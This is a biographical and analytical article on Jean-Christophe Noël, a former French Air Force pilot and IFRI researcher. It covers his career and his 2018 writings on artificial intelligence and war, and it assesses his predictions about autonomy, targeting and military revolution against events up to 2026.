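# Jean-Christophe Noël: from French Air Force officer to IFRI researcher on artificial intelligence and war

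## Who is Jean-Christophe Noël, and what posts did he hold before IFRI?

Jean-Christophe Noël is a French defence researcher and former fighter pilot who retired from the French Air Force as a colonel in 2017. He is an associate research fellow at the Security Studies Center of the Institut français des relations internationales (IFRI), an independent research institute in Paris. Readers interested in artificial intelligence will most likely know him for *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), an early French study of how AI might affect armies and war. After flying and before joining IFRI, he worked in air force headquarters, in the office of the air force's chief of staff, at a think tank in Washington and on the planning staff of the French foreign ministry.

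Nearly everything public about Noël's career before IFRI comes from a one-paragraph biography that IFRI has printed beside his work since 2018 with very few changes. It lists job titles and dates. Other sources make it easy to find out what those jobs normally involve, but most of what Noël himself did in them is hard to establish.

### Pilot and staff officer

According to his profile page, IFRI's *Jean-Christophe Noël*, he moved to headquarters "after a career as a fighter pilot". The page gives no aircraft, squadron, base, flying hours or operations, and no dates for when he joined the service or stopped flying. IFRI gives more detail about some other pilots. Noël contributed to a study of air superiority, Gorremans and Noël's *L'avenir de la supériorité aérienne* (2025), which includes a note on its lead author, Lieutenant Colonel Adrien Gorremans. The note lists the Mirage 2000 variants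 he flew, the squadron he commanded, 2,700 flying hours and 120 combat missions. IFRI's *Vincent Coquel*, the profile of another serving pilot, lists a Mirage 2000D, about 2,000 hours and 125 combat missions.

The reason may simply be that Gorremans and Coquel are serving officers whom the air force has placed at IFRI, and their recent flying helps qualify them for the job. Noël had left the service before his first IFRI study appeared, and that study was about AI. The public record does not show whether he flew in combat, for instance over Bosnia in 1995 or Kosovo in 1999, and the description "fighter pilot" does not establish that he did.

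After flying, Noël "held several positions in headquarters", working on "doctrine or prospective issues". Doctrine is the body of principles by which an armed force expects to fight. "Prospective" is an untranslated French noun meaning foresight, the organised study of possible futures, which French ministries and armed services employ people to do. An example from about the right period is *Faire face 2025*, a paper on the future of the air force. In 2006 the air force's review, *Penser les ailes françaises*, introduced it as the result of intense conceptual work by the air staff, prompted by General Richard Wolsztynski, then chief of staff. Whether Noël contributed to it is unknown. His biography has no titles or dates for his headquarters posts, so he could have held them before 2006, or some of them after 2010.

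Moving from a squadron to a staff post was ordinary. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces (2020), in its biography of a General Sabéné, lists deputy command of a fighter squadron at Dijon, the War College in Paris, the international affairs division of the defence staff and command of the air base in Djibouti. Noël's biography mentions neither a squadron command nor the War College, the usual gateway to senior rank in France. He may well have had one or both, since the biography is only five lines long.

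### The chief of staff's office, 2006 to 2009

Noël's first dated post was in the office of the air force chief of staff. The chief heads the service, but the chief of staff of the armed forces controls operations. According to a news report by Tran (2009), the air force chief determines the service's doctrine and advises that superior on how to deploy French aircraft. Noël's biography names neither Wolsztynski, who was still air force chief in 2006, nor General Stéphane Abrial, who held the post by June 2009.

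A French "cabinet" of this kind is a private office, not a cabinet of ministers. Its staff typically manage the chief's diary and correspondence, prepare files for meetings and draft the chief's public remarks. IFRI translates Noël's French title, "adjoint du chef de cabinet du chef d'état-major", as "deputy head of cabinet". The translation is fair, but it sounds grander than the original. "Adjoint" can mean a sole second-in-command or an assistant, so the French title doesn't show whether he stood in for the head of the office or simply worked for him.

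A second biographical note, at the top of Noël's article *The American origins of the Multi-Domain concept* in the air force journal *Vortex*, describes him as the chief's "speechwriter" for the same three years. The French version, *Les origines américaines du concept Multi-Domain*, has "rédacteur des discours", which means the same. This is compatible with the first note, which gives his rank in the office, but the task is more informative than the rank. A speechwriter has to know the service's position on every public question and put it in words that the chief can defend. That work is close to policy but doesn't include making it, and the evidence doesn't show that Noël set French air policy in those years.

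Such posts are a common career step for successful pilots. Coquel, for example, served as military assistant to the deputy chief of staff of the same service before joining IFRI.

### Washington, and a gap

In 2009 Noël became a military fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large think tank in Washington that works on defence and foreign policy. Military fellows are usually serving officers whom a think tank hosts for a limited period, often a year. They take part in research and events, share their practical knowledge of the forces, make contacts and learn how the host country debates strategy. IFRI gives its own resident officers the same title, and its 2026 staff list includes four military fellows in the Security Studies Center.

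IFRI dates the CSIS fellowship to 2009, while *Vortex* gives 2009 to 2010. The longer range is probably more complete, since it fits a stay that followed the academic year. Neither note includes a research subject, and there is no easily found CSIS page that names him. His later interest in American military concepts could naturally have come from a year in Washington, but no public source connects the two.

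Neither note covers the time between the end of his fellowship, in 2009 or 2010, and 2012. He was still in the air force, since he retired only in 2017, and an officer back from a fellowship would ordinarily return to a staff job. He may have held one of the undated headquarters posts during this period.

### The foreign ministry, 2012 to 2017

Noël's longest post with known dates was outside the defence ministry. For five years he was the expert on politico-military affairs at the Centre d'analyse, de prévision et de stratégie (CAPS), the foreign ministry's policy-planning and foresight staff. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the speaker who introduced CAPS's director, Manuel Lafont-Rapnouil, compared CAPS to the US State Department's Policy Planning Staff. Lafont-Rapnouil described its role as contributing to the thinking of the authorities.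 Planning staffs of this type are separate from the desks that handle daily diplomacy and have more time to look ahead. They write analyses for the minister and senior officials, and are supposed to question the ministry's assumptions.

"Politico-military" affairs involve both diplomacy and armed force, as in alliances, interventions, arms control and the military strength of other states. An officer in such a post normally explains to diplomats what forces can and cannot do. Not everyone who worked on security at CAPS came from the military. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, its policy officer for "Security and Global Affairs" from 2013 to 2016, had trained in philosophy, law and political science and held university positions in Canada, Britain and the United States, according to an Atlantic Council note on its contributors. Noël would have worked in a small group of officers and academics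 who wrote for the same readers, which is fair preparation for a think tank.

During those years, Western countries conducted air campaigns in the Sahel and against Islamic State in the Levant, and as a politico-military expert he almost certainly dealt with them. Most of what he wrote at CAPS is not public, because it works mainly for readers inside the government.

He retired from the air force in the same year his CAPS post ended. He was probably a serving officer on loan to the diplomats for all five years and left both together, but IFRI does not say so explicitly. Either way, he did not come to research straight from a military headquarters. By the time he published on AI, he had spent at least as long among foreign policy analysts, at CSIS and CAPS, as in the one air force office for which dates are given.

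### IFRI and the meaning of "associate"

Thierry de Montbrial founded IFRI in 1979. The institute studies international affairs for officials, companies, academics and journalists. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *French Institute of International Relations*, it has a team of about fifty, including some thirty permanent researchers. IFRI was an association under the French law of 1901 when Noël's first study appeared, and has been a foundation of recognised public utility since November 2022. It does not report to any ministry and relies largely on private donors, with more than 90 partner companies and organisations in 2026.

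IFRI is independent but has close ties to the state. Serving officers work in its Security Studies Center, in part through the Defense Research Unit, and the EU consortium's page lists an IFRI researcher, Éric-André Martin, who is also a member of the foreign ministry's planning staff. Noël, a retired colonel who had spent five years at CAPS, was joining people with similar careers.

Noël's biography doesn't include the date he joined IFRI. He was an associate there by October 2018, so he joined between leaving the air force in 2017 and that autumn. The first publication IFRI lists under his name is the AI study of 16 October 2018.

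In think tanks, an "associate" is generally a researcher who is attached to the institution but not on its permanent staff. Associates publish under its name and appear at its events, often alongside other work. IFRI does not define the term on its profile pages, but its staff list separates associate research fellows from research fellows, military fellows and advisers. *Focus stratégique*, the series that carried Noël's 2018 study, includes work by both IFRI researchers and outside experts. Whether IFRI pays Noël a regular fee, and whether he has had another employer since 2017, is not public. His 2018 study opens with the standard notice that its opinions are the author's alone.

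He is still an associate research fellow at IFRI in 2026. His current IFRI profile page, which mentions the institute's 2026 partners, gives that title and lists his research areas as air power, modern conflicts, and technology and defence. The page for Coquel also lists him among the associates.

### How much of this can be checked

The various copies of Noël's biography are so similar that they amount to little more than one source, and an error in the original would appear in all of them. An older English version on IFRI's site differs from today's by a verb tense or two. The EU consortium's version has "French Air Force HQ" in place of "headquarters" and adds a line on his work on disruptive technologies. The French note of January 2025 repeats that of October 2018 almost word for word.

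The French and English texts differ in substance only on his rank and retirement date. The French texts from 2018 and 2025 describe him as "un ancien officier de l'armée de l'Air" (a former air force officer) and give neither detail. The rank of colonel and the retirement date of 2017 appear only in the English text and its copy. That is no reason to doubt them, since the rank fits the posts he held and the date fits the end of his CAPS job, but both rest on a single sentence.

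The note in *Vortex* is the closest thing to a second source. The journal's first issue appeared in June 2021, according to IRSEM, the defence ministry's institute for strategic research. The note adds the speechwriting and the longer fellowship but omits CAPS, so the CAPS post rests on IFRI's paragraph alone. Noël was by then the journal's deputy editor-in-chief and very probably wrote the note himself, so it is not strictly independent. It still carries some weight because the journal is published by the air force's own centre for strategic aerospace studies (CESA), and it would have been strange to print a false claim about writing the chief of staff's speeches where officers who had served in the same years would see it. Firmer evidence of his military career could come from the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette, which publishes officers' promotions.

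Jean-Christophe Noël is not a rare name in France, so works catalogued under it may be by someone else. The defence ministry's library attributes the introduction to CESA's *L'armée de l'Air chinoise* (2023), an issue of *Vortex* on the Chinese air force, to a Jean-Christophe Noël. The record lists him as "historien" and gives only the century of his birth, but he is almost certainly the same man, given his position at the journal. Noël probably also wrote *Occupying without invading* (2013), an article on drones and strategy, though this is a little less certain. It appeared in *Politique étrangère*, IFRI's quarterly, while he was at CAPS, and the subject suits a former pilot who dealt with politico-military affairs, but the catalogue entry gives the author's name without his post.

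## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence and war?

Noël wrote about air power before he turned to artificial intelligence. He wrote about drones in 2013, air defences in 2017 and AI for the first time in October 2018, soon after the American, Chinese and French governments had all made military AI a priority. The dates are consistent with his earlier work and these government priorities leading him to AI, but this is an inference, since he doesn't explain in any of his three AI texts why he took up the subject.

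### The policy setting

Noël treats the American effort as the third of its kind. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on tactical nuclear weapons to make up for the larger Soviet armies in Europe. A second "offset strategy", based on computers, networks and guided weapons, worked against Iraq in 1991. By the mid-2010s Russia and China had adopted much of the same technology and could seriously hamper American forces trying to reach a war zone. The Pentagon responded with the Third Offset Strategy. Its main advocate, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, put his hopes in AI and autonomy. In 2017 Work launched Project Maven, which applies image recognition to drone footage. By April 2018 a senior Pentagon official counted 592 projects with some form of AI.

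China's State Council published its plan for a new generation of AI in July 2017 and described the technology as a new focus of international competition. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would be master of the world. Noël quotes this line. Thibout also quotes it in *La compétition mondiale de l’intelligence artificielle* and adds that by then each great power was displaying a strategic plan, as if AI held the secret of power.

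In France, Jean-Yves Le Drian, then defence minister, told a conference in February 2017 that AI was part of national sovereignty. On 16 March 2018 Florence Parly, the minister of the armed forces, presented a plan to gradually raise AI spending to 100 million euros a year and recruit about fifty more specialists. She presented it at the launch of Man Machine Teaming, a study of AI for combat aircraft led by the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. That month a report to the prime minister by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, named defence as one of four strategic sectors for AI investment.

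Parliament was also studying the wider subject of military digitisation. Becht and Gassilloud (2018) presented their *Rapport d’information sur les enjeux de la numérisation des armées* to the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale on 30 May. On 1 September France opened a defence innovation agency. In *L’Intelligence artificielle révolutionnera-t-elle l’art de la guerre ?*, Noël (2018) expected the agency to bring AI into the forces faster.

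Many of the press articles cited in the long study's footnotes are from April to June 2018, and the latest dated source is from August. Noël therefore did much of the work in the months after Parly's plan and Villani's report, when a French reader would have had good reason to want such a study. His study was also fairly early, coming out eleven months before the report of the ministry's own AI group, Task Force IA (2019).

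### Drones, air defences and IFRI

*Occupying without invading*, a 2013 article on drones, is the earliest known sign of his interest in military machines. The contents list of Politique étrangère (2013) gives Jean-Christophe Noël as its author, and a 2017 citation adds the rank of colonel, so the attribution is safe. He argued that drones let a state "occupy" territory from the air with little risk to its own people, and warned political leaders against using them lightly.

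The issue, IFRI's *The Future of War* (2013), printed Noël's article immediately after one on the robotics revolution by the American writer Peter W. Singer. Five years later, Noël drew on Singer's book *Wired for War* to describe the automatic modes of the Aegis ship-defence system and the tricks Iraqi insurgents used against bomb-disposal robots. So he had known some of the literature on military robots for years before AI became a fashionable subject in Paris.

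Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, Noël's colleague at CAPS, also contributed to the issue. In 2017 he co-edited a dictionary of war and peace for which Noël wrote the entry on "A2/AD" (anti-access and area denial), the use of missiles and other defences to keep an enemy out of a region. Noël's AI study also cites a report on information manipulation that Jeangène Vilmer co-wrote for CAPS and another institute in August 2018. Jeangène Vilmer may have helped Noël move from government work to publishing, though there is no documentary evidence of this.

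The dictionary entry is the clearest link to AI. Anti-access defences were the problem the Third Offset Strategy was meant to solve, so anyone who followed those defences closely would have come across the American debate on AI and autonomy.

IFRI's defence researchers were already working on the same problem. In *La suprématie aérienne en péril*, a book on threats to Western air supremacy, Brustlein, de Durand and Tenenbaum (2013) argued that good defensive systems could raise the cost of using Western aircraft beyond what governments would accept. The air force had commissioned the book, and its studies centre, CESA, had supervised it. General Patrice Sauvé, the head of CESA, titled his preface "Advantage to the defence?" Noël cites the book, which he dates to 2014, in his passage on surface-to-air defences, and cites his own dictionary entry in the next footnote. Élie Tenenbaum, who co-wrote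 the book, was editor-in-chief of *Focus stratégique* when the series published Noël's AI study.

The series had been covering related subjects for a decade. Noël cites four earlier issues, on effects-based military planning (2007), access denial (2010), hybrid war (2015) and military intelligence (2017). Another issue, *Drones-tueurs et éliminations ciblées* (2013), dealt with American drone strikes on al-Qaida. A study of AI by a former pilot suited this programme well. It is unknown whether IFRI asked for the study or Noël proposed it.

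### Three texts in seven weeks

The long study, *Focus stratégique* no. 84, came out on 16 October 2018 and has 78 pages and about 150 footnotes. Noël explains neural networks from the basics and refers readers to a lecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but he mentions Jomini, a strategist of the Napoleonic era, without introducing him. He seems to have been writing for officers, officials and researchers who knew more about war than about computing.

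On 5 November IFRI published Noël's six-page editorial *Comment l'intelligence artificielle va transformer la guerre* (Noël, 2018). It has no footnotes, opens with a short explanation of AI and uses bullet points for the main distinctions. Noël calls complete automation the "Terminator" model. These choices suggest that he had busy or general readers in mind.

The third text, twelve pages long with 24 footnotes, appeared online on 4 December in the foreign affairs journal *Politique étrangère*. Noël opens with the big powers' spending and Elon Musk's warning that AI might start a third world war. Near the end, he compares today's observer to someone in the sixteenth century trying to foresee what gunpowder would do.

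Much of the December article condenses the study, and the description of the robot "loyal wingman" is almost word for word the same. Noël changes the Chinese target from "the 2030s" to 2030 and adds the new French agency and a 2-billion-dollar programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also adds two references on the politics of automated war. He cites *Théorie du drone* (2013), by the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, for the debate over how drones affect the political cost of war, and Machiavelli, who blamed mercenaries for dulling the military spirit of Italian cities. Noël fears that citizens who leave their security to algorithms could lose their military spirit in the same way.

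All three texts are in French, but IFRI offers English summaries of the study and the article. The article's summary, *Will Artificial Intelligence Revolutionize the Art of War?* (Noël, 2018), ends with the reassurance that the worst is "by no means inevitable".

### The writers he relied on

Nothing in Noël's published biography suggests he trained in computing, and the study mainly synthesizes other people's work. Its footnotes cite one interview, with an unnamed military expert.

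Noël cites several people to define AI, including Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who then directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University. She defined AI as a computer system's capacity to do things that normally take human intelligence, such as seeing, recognising speech and making decisions. Noël notes that her examples are modest and that she thought researchers still had a "thorny" path ahead. Her career resembles his, but he doesn't comment on the similarity.

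Noël took his reason for looking mainly at the near future from Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, whom he introduces in the study as a French philosopher. In *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017), Ganascia argued that some companies and media figures promote talk of human extinction because it crowds out debate about the products they are selling. Noël says that his remarks on the subject owe a great deal to this book. He doesn't follow it entirely, since he devotes much of the last of the study's four parts to strong AI, the hypothetical kind that could do everything humans do. French officers could also read Ganascia directly in the defence review *Revue Défense Nationale*, which published his *La révolution de l’Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie* in 2018.

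Noël takes from the American political scientist Michael Horowitz the idea that AI is an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a tank. This idea shapes the whole study. If AI is a general technology, the study needs to examine how it changes tactics, staffs and organisations, because a survey of new weapons would miss most of its effects.

Horowitz also wrote a 2018 primer for policymakers with Paul Scharre, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Noël draws on it to explain how machines learn from rewards and to describe two pricing programs on Amazon. In 2011 the programs kept reacting to each other's prices until a biology book was listed at more than 23 million dollars. Noël presents this as a common example of how opposing machines might escalate.

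Kenneth Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had the most influence on the speculative parts. In *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018), Payne treated human strategy as a product of both body and mind, so a machine without fear or fatigue would reason about war differently. Noël adopts this idea and cites Payne for the view that AI would favour the attacker. In the December article, he also reports Payne's claim that war has had only one earlier transformation as deep as the one AI will bring, about a hundred thousand years ago, when changes in human cognition made war as we know it possible.

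Noël's discussion of China relies heavily on one report, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) by the analyst Elsa Kania. His account of how the Chinese army might use AI is therefore second-hand and largely reflects an American interpretation.

### Where his background may show

The study often uses examples from military aviation. Noël explains fast decision-making through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which the American aviator John Boyd first developed from the choices a fighter pilot makes in combat. He spends a full page on ALPHA, a program that beat a retired fighter pilot in a simulator. His examples of lost control include the Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003.

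As a former pilot, Noël probably found these examples easy to judge, but the American literature he was reading used them too. He takes the Patriot cases from an American journalist and a think-tank report. Aircraft were also central to French policy, through Dassault's study. Compared with other texts from 2018, his selection seems less unusual than his biography suggests.

A passage on robots as confidants for soldiers is more distinctive. Noël imagines machines that talk regularly with members of a unit and detect signs of depression or trauma. He asks whether they would rival the officer, quotes Marshal Lyautey's 1891 essay on the officer's social role, and worries that soldiers would see the robots as informers. These concerns come more from thinking about command than from flying.

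His longest historical example is the American use of data in Vietnam. Robert McNamara had taught at Harvard Business School and used statistics to manage Ford before he became secretary of defense. He put Alain Enthoven in charge of systems analysis at the Pentagon, and Enthoven hired bright young assistants, known as the "Whiz Kids", to process statistics by computer and guide decisions. Noël retells a famous story set in 1969, in which officials enter everything they know about the United States and Vietnam into a computer, from population to the size of the armies, to find out when America will win, and the result is that it won in 1964.

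The body count, the tally of enemy dead, did the most damage. According to General Douglas Kinnard, soldiers took needless risks to count corpses, and some died doing it. Units also falsified their figures to satisfy their superiors. Some of the most telling signs, such as whether villagers smiled at passing soldiers, were never entered into the system or could not be measured.

Noël thinks the Americans gathered too many indicators and thought too little about which ones mattered, but he doesn't conclude that statistics were useless. Bureaucratic inertia kept the list of indicators unchanged, and officers rotated out too quickly to commit to fixing it. He gives weight to Enthoven's defence that the war had suffered from too little analysis. On this account, even imprecise figures could have shown how each side was doing if someone had made the effort to interpret them.

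Enthoven was defending a system he had helped to run, so his testimony deserves some skepticism. Noël uses it only to argue that Vietnam is no reason to reject AI in strategy from the start. An officer who had worked on doctrine might well know this history, but Noël takes it from published works, including a 1988 article on computers in the war, so it is better evidence of what he had read than of what he had learned in the air force.

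### Reception

On 16 October, the day the study was released, Nathalie Guibert discussed it in *Le Monde* in an analysis titled *Les défis militaires de l'intelligence artificielle* (Guibert, 2018). The timing suggests that she had seen it in advance. She introduced Noël as a former air force pilot and picked out the ALPHA test and the loyal wingman. Her two opening quotations come from the study's half-page summary.

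She presented "military humanism", Noël's label for the view that humans must keep control of machines in war, as under threat. Her reading is slightly darker than his, since he also proposed a compromise in which one person directs a group of robots. She added material of her own, such as the several terabytes of data that a Rafale fighter produces per flight hour. She also spread the Pentagon's 2 billion dollars over five years, which makes the annual amount more than three times Parly's 100 million euros a year.

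In a student thesis, Konikowski, Liu and colleagues (2021) defined deep learning by citing a sentence from Noël's six-page editorial that is unrelated to war.

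## What did he conclude about AI and a military revolution, and how does it read in 2026?

Noël concluded that the AI of 2018 would probably not revolutionise war, that AI combined with automation might start a military revolution, and that a far more capable AI could change what war is. In 2026, he looks right about faster targeting and the value of cheap robots. His claim that AI would favour the attacker looks doubtful, at least on land. Today's language models fit neither of the two kinds of AI he described.

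### Weak AI and the revolution of the 1990s

In the long study, Noël defines AI as a set of techniques for arranging matter so that it performs cognitive tasks well, using methods that need not come from human experience. Weak AI, the only kind that existed in 2018, solves specific, limited problems. Strong AI would come close to human performance on every task people do.

He expected weak AI to extend the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) that analysts described after the 1991 Gulf War. In the December article, Noël defines an RMA as a change in tactics that follows when a new technology prompts new concepts, organisations and equipment. In the 1990s version, sensors covered the battlefield, computers merged their data, and a commander who could see the enemy's positions could strike at once. AI would add information about the enemy's doctrine, its generals' habits and its past behaviour.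 The slogan of the RMA was "see it, shoot it". Noël suggests "find it, manage it" for the age of AI, because a commander who knows more about a target can also choose to leave it alone and watch it.

AI would also speed up operations, since it observes and interprets events faster than a staff can. Noël concluded that this would help the attacker by weakening the defender's fortifications, camouflage and delaying tactics. If so, AI would overturn the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's maxim that defence is the stronger form of fighting.

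The advantage would vary by domain. Algorithms work best with a limited number of objects that follow fixed rules and interact little. Ships and aircraft are few, they obey known physical laws, and analysts can supply data on their engine performance and missile ranges. On land, soldiers and civilians add many more interactions, which makes predictions less accurate. The side with better AI would therefore win first at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and then use that control to coerce its enemy on land. Western forces have followed roughly this order since 1945, which is one reason Noël saw continuity.

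Noël didn't want armies to spend everything on AI. He calls massive investment in it a bet, and he cites the American researcher Stephen Biddle, who preferred well-trained troops with slightly older equipment to less prepared troops with the latest.

### The ALPHA simulation

Noël's best evidence for AI in air combat is an October 2015 simulation. Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, fought against ALPHA, a program from a small company founded by Nick Ernest, a University of Cincinnati graduate.

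Ernest and Cohen (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, explain that ALPHA sorts measurements into verbal categories such as "far away" or "very threatening" and applies if-then rules to them. Because an air battle would need far too many rules, the developers split it into smaller decisions, such as tactics, firing and evasion. A genetic algorithm then tunes the rules by generating many versions, testing them and combining the best performers into new ones. This technique differs from the deep learning that Noël credits with much of AI's recent progress.

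In the mission they analyse, two "blue" fighters face four "red" ones controlled by ALPHA. The fighters perform identically, but the blue side has longer-range missiles, twice as many per aircraft, and a radar plane in support. All the fighting takes place beyond visual range.

Lee never scored a kill, and ALPHA shot him down every time in the longer engagements, according to *Beyond video games* (Reilly, 2016), a university news story that Noël cites. ALPHA went on to beat other experts, even when its makers handicapped its aircraft in speed, turning, missiles and sensors. But the test was not independent, because Lee was a co-author of the paper and had given tactical advice that the company put straight into ALPHA's rules. Ernest and Cohen called the human trials preliminary.

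Noël writes that ALPHA assessed the situation and responded 250 times faster than its human opponent. He slightly misread his source, in which Reilly compared the time ALPHA took to plan with the time its opponents took to blink. The error hardly matters, because Reilly reports in the same article that ALPHA made decisions for four aircraft in under a millisecond, and Ernest and Cohen put human visual reaction time at 0.15 to 0.30 seconds. On those figures ALPHA was at least 150 times faster, not counting the time the pilot needed to think about tactics.

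Noël adds that this superiority had yet to be shown outside a simulator. The caveat matters because a simulator has few objects and known rules, the conditions in which he expected AI to do well. Ernest also described ALPHA modestly, telling WVXU (2016), a Cincinnati radio station, that it was "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem", which is close to Noël's definition of weak AI.

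In April 2024 DARPA announced that AI software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range practice combat against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots were on board, and the agency didn't disclose who won. The flights showed that such software can handle a real fighter in a dogfight, but not whether it can beat good pilots there, as ALPHA did in simulation.

### Automation and the three models

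Noël defines a military revolution as a change in how armies are built and fight that also changes politics and society, which makes it deeper than a revolution in military affairs (RMA). The definition follows from the case to which historians first applied the term, early modern Europe, where artillery and a renewed infantry required specialised institutions to make cannon and maintain soldiers on campaign. Only states could afford this, so they grew stronger.

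In October he thought weak AI would probably amplify existing strategies without revolutionising war. In December he added that the general spread of AI, combined with automation, could start a military revolution, helped by technologies such as directed-energy and hypersonic weapons. These statements are compatible because the second concerns later and better systems. But he gives no threshold at which an extended RMA would become a military revolution, so his prediction is hard to test.

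The November editorial has his clearest account of the forms automation might take. Noël describes three models:

- **The loyal wingman.** A robot stays close to a crewed aircraft, tank or ship. It carries extra sensors, ammunition or energy and takes only the initiatives its human leader orders.
- **The herd.** One person, the "shepherd", directs a group of robots that can move further away and work alone. The shepherd can send one to guard a distant area and authorise it in advance to fire under certain conditions.
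- **Full automation, or "Terminator".** An AI plans and executes the whole task, for instance by directing a swarm of small drones. It draws on past engagements, on thousands of simulated attacks against itself and on what it observes at the time.

Noël expected these models to compete, and thought the most effective in combat would probably prevail. The wingman was the closest to service, but something else could replace it within a generation or two. Whichever model prevailed, armies would need fewer soldiers and would send robots first into the most lethal areas. He doubted that this would spare the side using robots from serious harm, because an enemy beaten by them could still strike at civilians or economic interests elsewhere.

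### Military humanism and Noël's own view

The military humanists want people to keep control of machines in war. They have no manifesto, and their reasons differ. Noël sets out their case at length in the study.

Some of the objections are technical. A sticker on a stop sign caused one program to misclassify it as a speed limit sign, and tiny changes to the pixels in a photograph of a panda caused another to identify it as a gibbon with 99.3% certainty. Enemies also adapt. By 2007, Iraqi insurgents had devised more than 90 ways to set off their bombs. Control is another problem, because officers cannot follow a machine's reasoning in the time available and people tend to trust machines too much. Opponents can also avoid the contest, as Russia could by relying on nuclear weapons.

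Other objections would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. Winning battles doesn't settle a war, as Napoleon found in 1812 when his victory at the Moskova failed to shake the tsar. An AI might pick one unit for a diversion and another for the main assault, and the deaths would then be justified by an algorithm's calculation. Soldiers whose identity rests on facing death may also resent robots that take their place.

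Noël reports these arguments sympathetically but doesn't fully side with the humanists. He thinks their quarrel with the advocates of automation has become too polarised, and offers the herd as a third way. He cites David Mindell, a professor of aeronautics, who found that the Apollo programme and similar projects ended up at about 5 on a scale from 0 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). He also cites "centaur" chess, in which people play with computer help. In 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers won a tournament against grandmasters by choosing the computer suggestions that best suited each opponent. The chess example is weaker now, because today's programs are so strong that a human partner adds little.

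A more serious gap is that Noël doesn't answer his own suggestion that the shepherd's control might be an illusion, because the shepherd would see only the information the AI had selected. He goes on to call the partnership balanced and satisfactory. In November he conceded that where weapons move too fast for human thought, a human presence could become useless or counterproductive. He preferred human control, but he didn't think ethics alone would secure it against a faster enemy.

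### Strong AI, the general and extinction

The speculative part of Noël's argument starts from Clausewitz's "trinity", in which war combines the passions of the people, the reason of the political leadership, and the "free activity of the soul" of the general and the army. The general and the army use courage and talent to deal with chance, and the general matters because nobody can calculate a battle in advance.

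Noël supposes that a strong AI could calculate much of it. Like a satellite navigation system that reroutes a driver around traffic, it would indicate the best path, and a general who ignored it would be worse off. The general's judgement would matter less and less. Political leaders would state their aims, and machines would translate those aims into action down to the smallest tactical detail, with the level of violence matched to the political need. War would continue but no longer have a "grammar" of its own, and the warrior would disappear.

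The comparison with navigation is weak because a driver doesn't face an opponent who is trying to outwit him. An enemy with an equally strong AI would bring back much of the uncertainty that the first AI removed. Noël accepts that chance would remain, and elsewhere repeats the American saying that the enemy always has a vote. The argument also depends on politicians knowing what they want and stating it precisely, which they often avoid doing even with their own generals.

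Noël's treatment of human extinction changed between October and December. He opens the October study with the fears of Stephen Hawking and others, then sides with Ganascia's suspicion that such talk distracts from more immediate questions. He ends the December article by warning that strong AI or a superintelligence could endanger humanity in the longer term. People would then need to build technological, conceptual, operational and organisational barriers to make extinction less likely, as nuclear strategists had done.

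This is more a change of emphasis than a contradiction. Ganascia was arguing about what deserves attention now, and one can agree with him while taking a distant danger seriously. Still, the October text alone gives little hint that its author wanted safeguards against extinction. He doesn't describe those safeguards, and because nuclear weapons don't make their own plans, the nuclear precedent covers only part of the problem.

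### Faster targeting and slow advances

Noël's prediction about speed has held up well. He reported that in late 2017 Project Maven's software recognised the people, vehicles and buildings it was meant to find in 80% of cases. In the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, forces using the software's successor, the Maven Smart System, struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours. The number of targets comes from *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), an article by de Roucy-Rochegonde, who heads IFRI's centre on the geopolitics of technology.

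She also sets out the case for continuity. AI is used throughout the war in Ukraine, yet the armies still fight for ground metre by metre, among trenches and artillery, and the zone where drones threaten anyone who moves resembles the no man's land of 1916. The bombing of Gaza recalls that of Dresden or Tokyo. On this view, AI is one more tool, like the field telegraph and radar, in a long effort to make the battlefield transparent.

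The war in Ukraine counts against Noël's claim that AI would favour attack, although it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of cheap drones. The campaign against Iran looks more like his prediction, and the difference between the two wars fits his view that AI would do better in the air than on land. But Iran had no comparable AI to respond with, so the campaign may mostly reflect ordinary air superiority. De Roucy-Rochegonde notes that these wars have not yet pitted powers equally equipped with AI against each other.

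The resemblance to old wars may also mislead. She cites Peter W. Singer's comparison with Spain in 1936, where both sides dug trenches while tanks, radio and aircraft were emerging. Observers could learn little about the next war from those trenches.

### Robots, companies and the state

The models of automation arrived in a different order from the one Noël expected, with small, cheap machines reaching the most autonomous model first. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker revealed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. AI-coordinated swarms from the start-up Swarmer have been at the front since spring 2024. In April 2026 Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones. The American loyal wingmen YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A were still prototypes when they first flew,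 in August and October 2025. Noël had seen part of the reason for this order in 2018, when he wrote that AI could give quality to large numbers of simple robots at low cost.

Political effects are the better test of a military revolution. Cannon, his historical example, strengthened the state because nobody else could afford them, but AI has given private companies and armed groups a larger role. De Roucy-Rochegonde counts 10 non-state groups with access to armed drones in 2010 and 469 that used drones in attacks in 2025. In March 2026 the American war secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the military uses it would allow. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that the company had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability.

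That may overstate the company's power, since the designation also showed what a government can do to a supplier. Noël had noticed an early form of the problem when Google employees protested against Maven, though he treated it mainly as an advantage for China, where employees could not do the same. If AI is causing a military revolution, it seems so far to be making states more dependent on others, which is the kind of political change his definition requires.

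### Who is in control?

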